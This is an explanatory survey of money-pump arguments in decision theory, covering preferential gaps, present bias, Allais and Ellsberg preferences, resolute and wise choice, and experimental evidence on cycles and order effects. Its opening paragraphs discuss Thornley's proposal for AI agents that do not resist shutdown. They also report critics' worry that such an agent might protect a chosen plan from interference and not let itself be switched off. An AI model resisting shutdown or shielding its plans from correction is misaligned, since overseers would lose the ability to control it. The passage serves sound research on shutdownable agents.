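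The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. His agent would have preferences between courses of events in which it is shut down at the same time, so it could still do useful work. But it would have a gap between any two in which it is shut down at different times. A gap can remain when one option is slightly improved. If the agent were indifferent instead, a slightly better result would be enough to make it prefer a later shutdown and give something up to bring it about. Since the agent will also be uncertain about when it will be shut down, Thornley adds a principle for choosing between gambles.

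Critics worry that following a rule like Dynamic Strong Maximality would gradually close the gaps in an agent's preferences. Once the agent has settled on a plan, it might act as if it preferred that plan's result, and might protect the plan from interference. Defenders answer that the agent still had no preference between the plans when it chose one, just as a mule that can't rank hay and water doesn't come to prefer hay by walking towards it. One can also prove that some choices always remain open under the rule, even when the agent meets options it had never considered. But someone who wants to switch off a machine cares about what it does after it has picked a plan, and its lack of preference beforehand doesn't guarantee that it will let them switch it off.

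## Preferences that shift as time passes or chance resolves

The pumps for cycles and gaps work on agents whose preferences stay the same throughout. But an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive at every moment can also lose money if those preferences change in a way that she or an exploiter can predict. Dynamic inconsistency means preferring a plan now and predictably preferring to abandon it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Shefrin (2025) explains that the term covers both people who keep putting off a task and people who plan to accept a risk and then change their minds as events unfold.

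### Discounting the future

The economist Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans how to spend a fixed stock of wealth over time will carry out her plan. He assumed that she can rank all the possible plans transitively, and that her means and desires turn out just as she expected. At time τ, she gives each plan the value

∑ λ(t − τ) · u(cₜ, t),

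added up over every date t. Here u is the satisfaction she gets from consuming the amount cₜ on that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. (Strotz treated time as continuous, so he used an integral instead of a sum.)

The formula separates two reasons for caring more about one date than another. Someone may especially want champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, a reason that depends on the date itself and is as strong in January as in August. She may also care more about champagne next week than next year simply because next week is nearer. Only the second reason can make her abandon a plan, because dates get nearer as time passes.

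Even then, she may stick to her plan. Strotz proved that she is certain to if and only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that λ(d) = kᵈ for a delay of d. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is then k whether she decides in 1956 or in 1957. With any other weights, this ratio can change as the dates come closer.

For example, compare two savers. One halves the value of money for each day she has to wait. The other halves the value of any money she can't have immediately, however long the wait. The table shows what two claims are worth to each of them.

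| | $100 due on day 1 | $150 due on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First saver, on day 0 | $50 | $37.50 |
| First saver, on day 1 | $100 | $75 |
| Second saver, on day 0 | $50 | $75 |
| Second saver, on day 1 | $100 | $75 |

The first saver is more impatient, but she prefers the $100 on both days. The second saver switches from preferring the $150 on day 0 to preferring the $100 on day 1, a pattern economists call present bias.

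### Charging for a change of mind

A dealer can make money from the second saver. Suppose she owns the claim to $100 due on day 1. On day 0, he offers to swap it for the claim to $150 due on day 2 if she pays him $10. The new claim is worth $25 more to her, so she pays. On day 1, he offers to swap the claims back for another $10. The $100 is now due and the other claim is still worth only $75 to her, so she pays again. She ends up with the $100 she would have had anyway, but has paid the dealer $20.

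The stamp dealer could take his customer round her preference cycle several times in an afternoon. The saver's preferences aren't cyclic on either day, so her dealer has to wait for them to reverse. After she collects her $100, he can't start again until she has another claim to trade.

The scheme works if the saver is myopic, or if she is naive and expects to keep the later claim. A sophisticated saver foresees that she would swap back. The two swaps would cost her $10 today and leave her with $90 tomorrow, which is worth $45 to her today. The net value of $35 is less than the $50 her original claim is worth to her, so she refuses the first swap.

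The dealer can still exploit her by announcing an offer that she will pay him to withdraw. Suppose she owns the claim to $150 due on day 2, and he announces that he will offer her $90 in cash for it on day 1.

```
Node 1 (day 0) --- pay ---> $150 on day 2, less the fee
   |
   +------ refuse ---> Node 2 (day 1) --- accept ---> $90 on day 1
                          |
                          +------ refuse ---> $150 on day 2
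```

On day 1 she would accept the $90, because the claim will be worth only $75 to her then. On day 0 she would rather keep the claim, because it is worth $75 to her and $90 tomorrow is worth only $45. She will therefore pay up to $30 on day 0 to have the offer withdrawn. Like the professor who paid the dean not to offer him contract B, she can't count on herself to refuse later.

Strotz thought it was rational to pay for protection from one's own later choices, and he called this precommitment. His examples included insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which people use despite the low returns. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would precommit even more often if they knew their future wants and opportunities. Unlike a savings club, which protects its members from a temptation they already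 face, the dealer creates the temptation and then charges to remove it.

Someone who controls the timing of a choice can also steer the saver without charging her anything. He can get her to take the $150 by asking for a binding choice on day 0, or the $100 by asking on day 1. Strotz noticed that the US Army offered volunteers a period of leave starting on the day they enlisted. He thought this attracted men who wanted the security of army life, but not yet. Used-car sellers similarly asked for no down payment and no payments for the first two months.

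### The independence axiom

The outcome of a chance event can reverse a preference just as the passing of a day can. This happens to some agents who violate independence, which is one of the two axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds to completeness and transitivity. Let XpZ be a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. A common version of independence requires that, for any p above 0 and below 1,

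if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ.

If an agent prefers one prospect to another, she should still prefer the first when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Gustafsson gives an example of someone who violates this axiom for understandable reasons. She prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing in either case and $3 million is the bigger prize. Adding a one-in-three chance of getting nothing to both options in the first pair produces the second pair, so independence requires her to prefer the $1 million there too.

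### Paying to keep a gamble

Suppose she owns a ticket that depends on a die and a coin. If the die shows 1 or 2, the ticket is worthless. Otherwise someone tosses the coin, and she wins $3 million if it lands heads. Her overall chance of winning is one in three. A dealer tells her that if the die shows 3 or more, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket before the coin toss. If she pays him $100 now, he won't make the offer.

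```
Node 1 --- pay $100 ---> 1-in-3 chance of $3M, less $100
   |
   +------ refuse ---> Die --- 1 or 2 ---> nothing
                        |
                        +--- 3 or more ---> Node 2 --- sell ---> $1M

|

+--- keep ---> 1-in-2 chance of $3M
```

At node 2, she would sell the ticket, because she prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million. So if she refuses to pay at node 1, she has a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $100, so she pays.

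| | Die shows 1 or 2 | 3 or more, then heads | 3 or more, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay and keep the ticket | Nothing | $3M | Nothing |
| Pay in advance | Lose $100 | $3M less $100 | Lose $100 |
| Refuse to pay and sell the ticket | Nothing | $1M | $1M |

However the die and the coin land, she has $100 less than if she had refused both offers. The dealer isn't bluffing, because a one-in-two chance of $3 million is worth $1.5 million on average, and he would gladly buy it for $1 million.

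A myopic agent wouldn't pay at node 1, but the dealer can exploit her with two swaps, as he did the saver. She starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if the die shows 3 or more, and pays $100 to swap it for the $3 million ticket. If the die then shows 3 or more, she pays another $100 to swap that ticket for $1 million. She ends up with $200 less than if she had kept her first ticket, or $100 less if the die shows 1 or 2.

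Elga and Gustafsson show that both methods work more generally. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y now, but knows that once she learns whether some event has happened, she will no longer prefer X either way. If she is sophisticated, she will pay in advance to avoid having a later choice between X and Y. If she is myopic or naive, she will pay for X and later give it up for Y.

The pump with the $3 million ticket doesn't require the agent's preferences to be complete or transitive. Like the Upfront Money Pump, it needs only the weaker assumption about trust after a mistake. But it works only on an agent whose preference reverses, so it doesn't work on someone who prefers $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million but is indifferent between the two gambles with smaller chances.

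Gustafsson deals with this case by reducing the $1 million to $999,900. The agent still prefers this to the one-in-two chance of $3 million. But she prefers a two-in-three chance of $1 million to a two-in-three chance of $999,900. Since she is indifferent between the two-in-three chance of $1 million and the one-in-three chance of $3 million, she also prefers the latter to the two-in-three chance of $999,900 if her preferences are transitive. This is the reversal required for the pump. The method doesn't work if she has a preferential gap between the two original gambles instead of being indifferent, so Gustafsson needs completeness to rule that out.

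### Allais and Ellsberg preferences

The best-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described it in 1953. It involves four gambles.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $5M | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where both gambles in the first choice give $1 million and both gambles in the second give nothing. If a result shared by both gambles in a choice makes no difference to which one is preferable, anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

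We can't tell from these preferences what the person would choose if the 89% possibility were ruled out, so the ticket pump might not work on her. Gustafsson uses a different pump, adapted from a 1968 example by Howard Raiffa. A coin toss will give her gamble 3 if it lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer, for $40, to replace gamble 3 with gamble 4, or gamble 2 with gamble 1. Before the toss, she can pay him $20 not to make either offer.

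If she prefers gambles 4 and 1 by a large enough margin, she will accept whichever swap he offers. But before the toss, her overall chances are the same with the swaps as without them: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The swaps would cost her $40 without improving her chances, so she pays $20 to avoid them. She could have refused all the offers and paid nothing.

This argument assumes that she prefers a gamble to one that offers slightly worse results with the same chances. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger principle. The agent could avoid paying the $20 by judging the swaps separately for heads and tails, as the professor could judge his contracts separately for each roll of the die. But she would then willingly pay $40 for the same chances she already had.

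In Daniel Ellsberg's example, published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But they also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds. Like the 89% column in Allais's example, a yellow ball gives the same result under both bets in each choice.

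Gustafsson's pump works here too. Suppose the agent gets the bet on red or yellow if a coin lands heads, and the bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to swap the bet on red or yellow for one on black or yellow, or the bet on black for one on red. With or without the swaps, each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin. Before the toss, her chance of winning is therefore one half however many black balls there are, so her dislike of unknown odds gives her no reason to value the swaps. She will pay a small fee then to avoid paying a larger one for a swap later.

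In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the agent learns whether balls from two urns match. The pump doesn't need a coin with known odds. They present it as a reply to Ellsberg, who had denied that such preferences amount to "throwing away utility".

### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence without relying on exploitation. He considered an agent who faces every possible finite decision tree. His main assumption, in Elga and Gustafsson's summary, is roughly that a series of choices in a tree is acceptable exactly when the agent would accept the corresponding plan if she had to choose a complete plan at the start. Hammond called this consequentialism. He also assumed a form of separability, on which the agent chooses at each node as she would if the tree began there.

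Two decision trees show how these assumptions lead to independence. In the first, the agent chooses before a die roll between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. In the second, the die roll comes first, and if it shows 3 or more, she chooses between $1 million and a one-in-two chance of $3 million. Both trees offer the same two plans, so consequentialism requires her to accept the same ones in each. Separability requires her choice after the roll to be the one she would make if there had been no die. So if she prefers $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, she should also prefer a two-in-three chance of $1 million to a one-in-three chance of $3 million.

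Similar reasoning gives a complete and transitive ranking. The tenant who shortlists the cheapest flat and the largest one would reject the middle flat if she compared all three. But suppose she can either take the cheapest flat now or choose later between the other two. She would then find the middle flat acceptable at the later choice. This violates Hammond's assumptions, even though her shortlists are path independent. Hammond added an assumption of continuity and concluded that the agent must maximise expected utility.

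An agent who violates one of Hammond's assumptions doesn't necessarily lose anything. A sophisticated ticket holder violates consequentialism because she would sell the ticket for $1 million after the die roll but would have kept it if she could have chosen a complete plan at the start. A resolute ticket holder violates separability because she would keep the ticket after the roll but would have taken the $1 million if the tree had begun there. Hammond's argument gives either agent a reason to change only if she already finds the assumption she violates plausible. The pump gives the sophisticated agent another reason, because the dealer can charge her for the difference between what she would plan and what she would do.

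### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers reject expected utility because of cases in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if utility has no upper limit, he can always promise enough to make paying him worthwhile. A possible answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that agents who do this violate independence and continuity, and that exploiters can use both violations against them.

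For example, suppose an agent ignores any probability below one in a billion. She prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize to $100 for sure. But if both options depend on a coin landing heads, the chance of the prize falls to one in two billion, so she ignores it and prefers the one-in-two chance of $100. Suppose she already has that chance of $100, and a dealer tells her that if the coin lands heads, he will offer to swap the $100 for the one-in-a-billion chance of the prize. She will pay him beforehand not to make the offer, just as the ticket holder did.

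Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that

XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

So if the chance of getting Z instead of X is small enough, the gamble is still better than Y. An agent with a sharp threshold violates this. Suppose she has a one-in-a-billion chance of the prize, but a tiny chance that her ticket is void puts her overall chance just below the threshold. The ticket is then worthless to her, so she would pay a fixed amount to make sure it is valid, however unlikely it is to be void. The dealer would almost never have to give her anything in return. Gustafsson calls a scheme like this almost a money pump, because the agent does get a slightly better chance of winning.

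In her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), which contains an earlier version of her article, Kosonen considers whether resolute choice or Ahmed's self-regulation could protect such agents from the independence pump. She finds no plausible way for them to avoid it and concludes that the pump greatly weakens the case for ignoring tiny probabilities.

### Cycles, changes of mind and past risks

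The preferences in a cycle conflict at a single time, so an exploiter doesn't have to wait for anything to change. The saver's preferences conflict only across days. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another, each with his own view of how to share the proceeds. If one brother sold a field and the next bought it back, a broker could collect two fees, but this wouldn't show that either brother's preferences were irrational.

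Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict, as long as the person takes it into account when she plans. But unlike the brothers, the saver pays all the fees herself, and on both days she would rather have the $100 without having paid them. The pump therefore gives her a reason to make the two days' preferences agree, though it doesn't show which she should change. Philosophers have used bets to make a similar argument about people whose beliefs change predictably.

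The ticket holder's attitude to risk stays the same. She would rank the same four gambles the same way before and after the die roll. Her choice changes because the roll has ruled out one of the possibilities, and she ignores that possibility when she decides whether to sell.

Elga and Gustafsson use the example of a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500 to defend ignoring possibilities that have been ruled out. Someone who learns that the number is either 5 or 18 has no reason to care what her ticket would have paid for any other number. They argue that one can accept this principle without already accepting independence, because it concerns only her preferences after she has learned something. Many theories that allow Allais or Ellsberg preferences are compatible with the principle.

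The economist Mark Machina rejected this step and held that a risk someone has already run can still affect what she should choose. On his view, the ticket holder can refuse the $1 million after the die roll because she has already borne a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. Her preference then never reverses, and she has no reason to pay the dealer.

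## Holding to a plan as a defence

The ticket holder who counts the risks she has already run turns down $1 million that she would have taken if the decision tree had begun after the die roll. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that agents should in general be willing to choose this way. His resolute chooser considers every outcome she could reach, picks one worth having, adopts a plan that leads to it, and carries out each step.

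Suppose the professor in the Upfront Money Pump is resolute and plans to refuse all three offers. He refuses the first because he would rather keep contract A for free than pay $20 for it. He refuses the second because he prefers A to B and expects to end up with A. Only the last refusal requires him to be resolute, because he prefers C to A and no more offers will follow. He refuses as planned, so he keeps A and pays the dean nothing.

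He could also have planned to take B or C, and he needs some way to decide between them. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing, so that no cycle is vicious.

### Doing better by one's own lights

McClennen argues that sophisticated choosers do worse by their own standards than resolute choosers. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates the difference with an example Peter Hammond published in 1976. A man is considering taking an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

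A myopic chooser starts taking a drug and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts, which is only his second choice. A resolute chooser starts, stops as planned and gets what he most wanted. Few people would trust themselves to stop, but the same comparison applies to the money pumps.

| | Sophisticated chooser | Resolute chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Never starts | Starts, then stops in time |
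| Upfront Money Pump | Pays $20 to keep A | Keeps A for free |
| Ticket for $3 million | Pays $100 to keep the ticket | Keeps the ticket for free |

The professor is a better example for McClennen than the addict, because the professor's preferences never change. At the last offer he prefers C to A, but he always prefers getting A for free to paying $20 for it. A sophisticated colleague with the same preferences ends up with the same job and less money.

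### Risks already borne

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defended a similar way of choosing for people whose preferences between gambles aren't separable. How such people compare two prizes in one event can depend on what they would have won in another, as in Allais's example. He held that such a person regards a past risk as consumed rather than irrelevant. At each later choice she should therefore apply her original preferences to the whole original gamble, including the parts that can no longer happen. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to resolute choice.

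Machina gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. This violates the stronger forms of the independence axiom, which imply that a coin toss between two equally good results is no better than either result. She tosses the coin, and one child wins. The other child could argue that the mother still has the same options as before, so she should toss again, and keep tossing for as long as she prefers a toss to handing over the treat. She refuses, because the child who lost has already had a fair chance.

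Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* why a second toss wouldn't be fair. Suppose the first child wins on heads, but the mother tosses again whenever the first toss lands heads. The first child then needs two heads in a row, so she has a one in four chance of getting the treat and the second child has a three in four chance. By tossing again, the mother would take back half of the chance she had given the first child.

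They argue that she should stand by the toss even if doing so wasted a little of the treat and she could give all of it to a third child instead. Once the coin has landed, switching to the third child would avoid the waste, but it would also destroy a benefit she has already given the other two, if a fair chance is worth something in itself.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this reasoning helps people with Allais preferences. If the ticket holder wants to avoid risk or regret, she can do so by taking the $1 million after the die roll, whatever risk she ran earlier. They therefore think she should plan to sell. To defend her original preferences, they instead reject the assumption that a plan is worth the same as a single gamble with the same chances. She may prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million when a single draw decides the outcome, and still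 prefer the plan to sell when she will have a chance to make sure of the million. She then has no reason to pay the dealer to withdraw his offer.

They treat Ellsberg's urn in the same way. Before the draw, a bet on red has a known chance of one in three. If the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red could be anything from one in three to certainty, depending on how many black balls there are. An agent who wanted known odds would ignore this change if she resolutely kept to her original bet. So the mother's refusal to toss again is a good reason to let the past matter in some cases, but doesn't establish Machina's view for every kind of gamble.

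### Separability as the point in dispute

By refusing C, the resolute professor violates separability, the principle that his choice should depend only on the outcomes he can still reach. He would have accepted C in exchange for A if the dean had made no earlier offers, so separability requires him to accept the same trade when it comes as the third offer. He may remember refusing B, but separability does not allow him to treat that as a reason to refuse C.

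The argument for separability is that the professor can't change what has already happened, so it seems he should choose by what he can still bring about. The mother seems to be a counterexample, because her past coin toss affects what she should do now. But we can also describe her options so that she satisfies separability. Giving the treat to the child who won the toss is then a different outcome from giving it to the child who lost, and she prefers the first. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description.

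The pumps against agents who look ahead all rely on separability, so anyone defending these pumps has to argue for it. Gustafsson does so by asking how a resolute agent could keep to his plan. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all. One is that the agent follows a plan unless he prefers to depart from it. This answer concerns agents with preferential gaps, and it doesn't help the professor, who does prefer to depart. Under each of the other five, the professor would refuse C.

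### How the professor could refuse the last offer

The simplest answer is that the professor still prefers C but refuses it. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the professor's preferences are supposed to reflect everything he cares about, so he has nothing to gain by refusing. McClennen's supporters can reply that the refusal is part of a plan that saves him $20. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But at the last offer the professor is choosing between A and C, and refusing C no longer saves him anything.

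The best reply is that an agent who accepts Gustafsson's argument will always have to pay. If the professor would find it convincing at the last offer, he can foresee this at the first and will pay the $20; otherwise he keeps his money. Gustafsson judges the last choice by itself, while McClennen judges a way of making the whole series of choices. Neither can refute the other without first showing which of the two should be judged for rationality.

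According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's own explanation is that adopting a plan changes what the agent considers worth choosing. Once the professor has decided to keep A, he prefers it to C, so he isn't tempted. But he now prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is an ordinary ranking. Gustafsson points out that if an agent has to give up his cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, the money-pump argument has succeeded. The professor could go back to his old preferences after the dean leaves, but it is hard to defend preferences that he has to drop whenever someone might exploit them.

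Gustafsson also objects that changing one's preferences is an extra option, which the original tree doesn't include. If we add it, we can also suppose that, for the professor, the effort of talking himself out of wanting C would be as bad as losing $30. He would then do better to pay the dean $20.

Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection to resolute choice in general. He says a resolute agent is not a robot, because the professor still has to respond to each offer and could depart from his plan every time. Carrying out the plan therefore consists of moves that are already in the decision tree. This is a good answer if being resolute means making those choices, but it is less convincing if a change of preference at the start makes him follow the plan.

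A third possibility is that adopting the plan makes the professor unable to accept C, which Gustafsson finds implausible because people who have decided to refuse something can usually still accept it. Such a plan would also add an option to the tree, as changing his preferences did. People do sometimes bind themselves, as Strotz's savers did by joining a Christmas club, but this changes which offers they can accept later, and the pump concerns an agent who can still accept them all.

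The professor might instead have a preference about his preferences. He wants C more than A, but he also wants to be someone who keeps to his plans, or who doesn't let others exploit him, and he acts on this second desire. Gustafsson replies that if the desire is strong enough to determine what the professor does, it is one of the things he cares about and should count in his overall preferences. The professor's defenders can accept this, but they then have to describe the outcomes in a way that shows whether he kept to his plan.

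### How finely to describe outcomes

On this last account, the professor's final choice is between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it". He can prefer the first even though he prefers C to A when no plan is involved. He then never acts against his preferences. He doesn't violate separability either, because the outcome now includes whether he kept to the plan.

But one could defend any choices in this way. The stamp collector could say that getting stamp C when she could have kept A is a different outcome from getting C when she could have had B. If we described options like this, her preferences would no longer form a cycle, and neither would anyone else's, so transitivity would rule out no choices. Such descriptions also limit which decision trees are possible. For example, "A after refusing B" can't be an outcome in a tree where nobody offers B.

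Gustafsson therefore proposes a limit, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. In the mountaineering example, cowardice makes the outcome different because a rational person may care about it. "A after refusing B" and plain A are the same if a rational person can't care about having refused B.

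To apply this principle, we need to know what a rational person may care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from purely formal decision theory, which doesn't limit what a person may care about. He argues that the professor has no reason to care about his plan at the last offer, because his reasons for adopting it no longer apply and having once decided to do something isn't by itself a reason to do it. Leaving the plan aside, the professor would have preferred C to A even when he made the plan.

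Gustafsson makes much the same point about a desire not to be money pumped. In the standard pump, the professor has already lost his chance to keep A for free by the time the dean offers to sell it back to him, and that loss is a sunk cost.

The Upfront Money Pump seems to avoid this objection, because at the first offer he could still keep A for free. But once he has refused to pay, he can no longer be pumped, so a desire not to be pumped wouldn't stop him from taking B. He can foresee this, so Gustafsson concludes that he should regard A as already lost. If he refused to pay, he would give up A minus $20 for B, which he likes less, only to avoid paying for something he wasn't going to keep for free anyway.

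Defenders of fine descriptions can reply that the past sometimes matters. The mother isn't honouring a sunk cost when she gives the treat to the child who won the toss. But the toss gave that child a claim to the treat, while the professor's plan gave nobody a claim to anything. The mother's example therefore shows that an outcome's description sometimes has to include its history, but it doesn't explain why the professor should care about his plan. If he just values keeping to his plans, Gustafsson can call this irrational only by relying on a view about what is worth caring about.

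### Wise choice

Rabinowicz's "wise choice", which he first sketched in 1995, lies between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise chooser considers every plan but counts as feasible only those she expects to carry out if she adopts them. She then picks the feasible plan with the best result, or one with an acceptable result if there is no best. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, she takes into account that adopting a plan may affect what she does later.

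In the Upfront Money Pump, a wise professor's best choice depends on how well he can keep to a plan. If he expects to stick to a plan to refuse C, he can keep A for free. If he expects to take C despite the plan, that plan isn't feasible. Planning to refuse B and then take C isn't feasible for him either, because he would take B when the dean offered it. His only options are then to pay $20 to keep A or to end up with B, so he pays.

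Rabinowicz thinks that the ability to keep to plans is valuable, that people have it in varying degrees, and that it is usually stronger over short periods. But he denies that rationality requires it. What someone should do now depends on her present beliefs and values. She has to take into account whether she can control her later choices, as she would any other fact about her situation.

Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a married couple who own things together but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A dealer can charge the wife to swap X for Y, the husband to swap Y for Z, and the wife again to swap Z for X. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences and each swap was reasonable for the one who made it. He concludes that it would be good for them to coordinate, but that neither is irrational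 if they don't.

The comparison suits someone whose preferences change, such as the saver who wants the later payment on one day and the earlier one on the next. It suits the professor less well, because his preferences are the same at every offer, so he has no later self to disagree with. Wise choice is still sensible for both of them, since an agent who can't keep to a plan gains nothing by adopting it.

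### Gambles as means to an end

Choosing against one's preferences is easier to defend when those preferences are between gambles. The ticket holder wants money. Her preferences between gambles may also be part of what she wants, or they may only reflect how she goes about getting money. There is an argument that her preferences are not irrational in either case.

Suppose first that having the gamble she prefers is one of her ends. Paying the $100 is then the best way to get what she wants before the die roll, and selling the ticket is the best way after it. She ends up with less money than she could have had, but at each step she has pursued her ends as well as she could. If gambles can be ends in themselves, we can't even criticise someone who takes $10 for sure over a coin toss between $20 and $30, as long as she likes certainty enough.

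Suppose that she cares only about how much money she ends up with. Paying the $100 is then clearly a mistake, because she could have had $100 more however the die and the coin landed. She can avoid this mistake without changing her preferences by keeping the ticket after the roll, even though she would rather sell it. If someone who cares only about cookies has to choose between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100, either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. Selling the ticket and keeping it are likewise both reasonable ways to pursue money, so it isn't irrational for her to take the one she likes less.

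A sophisticated chooser might object that she can't keep the ticket because she knows she would sell it. But she would sell it only because she always follows her preferences between gambles, and nothing requires her to follow them if they aren't among her ends. Defenders of expected utility could answer that rationality allows only one attitude to such gambles, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on the pump.

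This argument doesn't help the professor, because he isn't choosing between gambles. He prefers contract C itself to contract A, so refusing C would leave him with the outcome he wants less.

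## Order effects, cycles and attempted pumps in experiments and markets

The professor, the saver and the ticket holder always choose as their preferences and their style of choice imply. Real people are less predictable, and a researcher sees only what they choose. Someone whose choices form a cycle may have cyclic preferences, or she may have made a mistake or changed her mind. Order effects are easier to establish, because a researcher can present the same options in different orders and compare the choices.

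### Names on a ballot

California officials set the order of candidates on statewide ballots by drawing the letters of the alphabet at random, then rotate the list from one district to the next. Because chance decides who is listed first in each district, a consistent advantage for the first name must come from its position. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002.

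In general elections, being listed first on the ballot helped minor-party candidates but made no detectable difference to major-party candidates. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being first, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote. In nonpartisan races, the first candidate gained about three points. Order seems to matter most when voters have little other information to guide them, since candidates in a primary share a party and those in a nonpartisan race have no party label.

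In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2013) studied city council and school board elections in California. They found that candidates listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without order effects. Voters in these elections often fill several seats at once, and standard models of satisficing, in which people choose the first acceptable options they see, couldn't fully explain the results.

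An official who could choose the order would therefore have some power over the result, but far less than the controller who could make a myopic chooser take any option in a cycle. Rotating the order of the names spreads the advantage among the candidates without changing how anyone votes.

### A committee steered on purpose

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe experiments in which a committee had to choose one of several options by a series of votes. Each vote divided the remaining options into two groups and eliminated one group. Plott and Levine knew the members' preferences and designed the series to lead to an option they had picked beforehand.

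To do this, they had to predict how people vote between groups of options. They assumed that some members vote for the group containing their favourite option, some vote against the group containing their least favourite, and others vote for the group they like better on average. None of these rules requires a member to predict later votes. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, the agenda can influence a committee's decision.

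They had earlier tried the method outside the laboratory. Levine belonged to a flying club that was choosing a new fleet of aircraft, and the two of them drew up an agenda to favour the fleet he wanted, which the club then chose. This is only one case, and it depended on knowing a lot about the members, but it shows that an agenda setter can sometimes steer a real group that cares about the result.

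### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he used five gambles with slightly different prizes and chances of winning.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

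Tversky showed the prizes as numbers but each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to see. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and so to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But he expected them to notice the larger difference in chances between A and E, and to prefer E. The coffee drinker's cycle similarly arises from differences too small to taste.

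Eighteen students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most likely to show the pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks. Most tended to choose as he had predicted. The result shows that some people can be led into a cycle with carefully designed options, but it can't show how common cycles are because he had selected these eight.

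### Telling a cycle from noise

Because the students didn't make the same choice all 20 times, Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she should choose A over C at least half the time. Someone with a fixed ranking who occasionally makes a mistake will satisfy this in the long run, but in 20 choices she may seem to violate it by chance. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a better test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students.

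A more basic problem is that a person's choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if she never has a cyclic preference. Suppose her ranking is always transitive but varies from one moment to the next. A third of the time she ranks the options A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with one person's three rankings in place of the three groups of voters.

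In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that researchers should instead test whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So however a person's rankings vary,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

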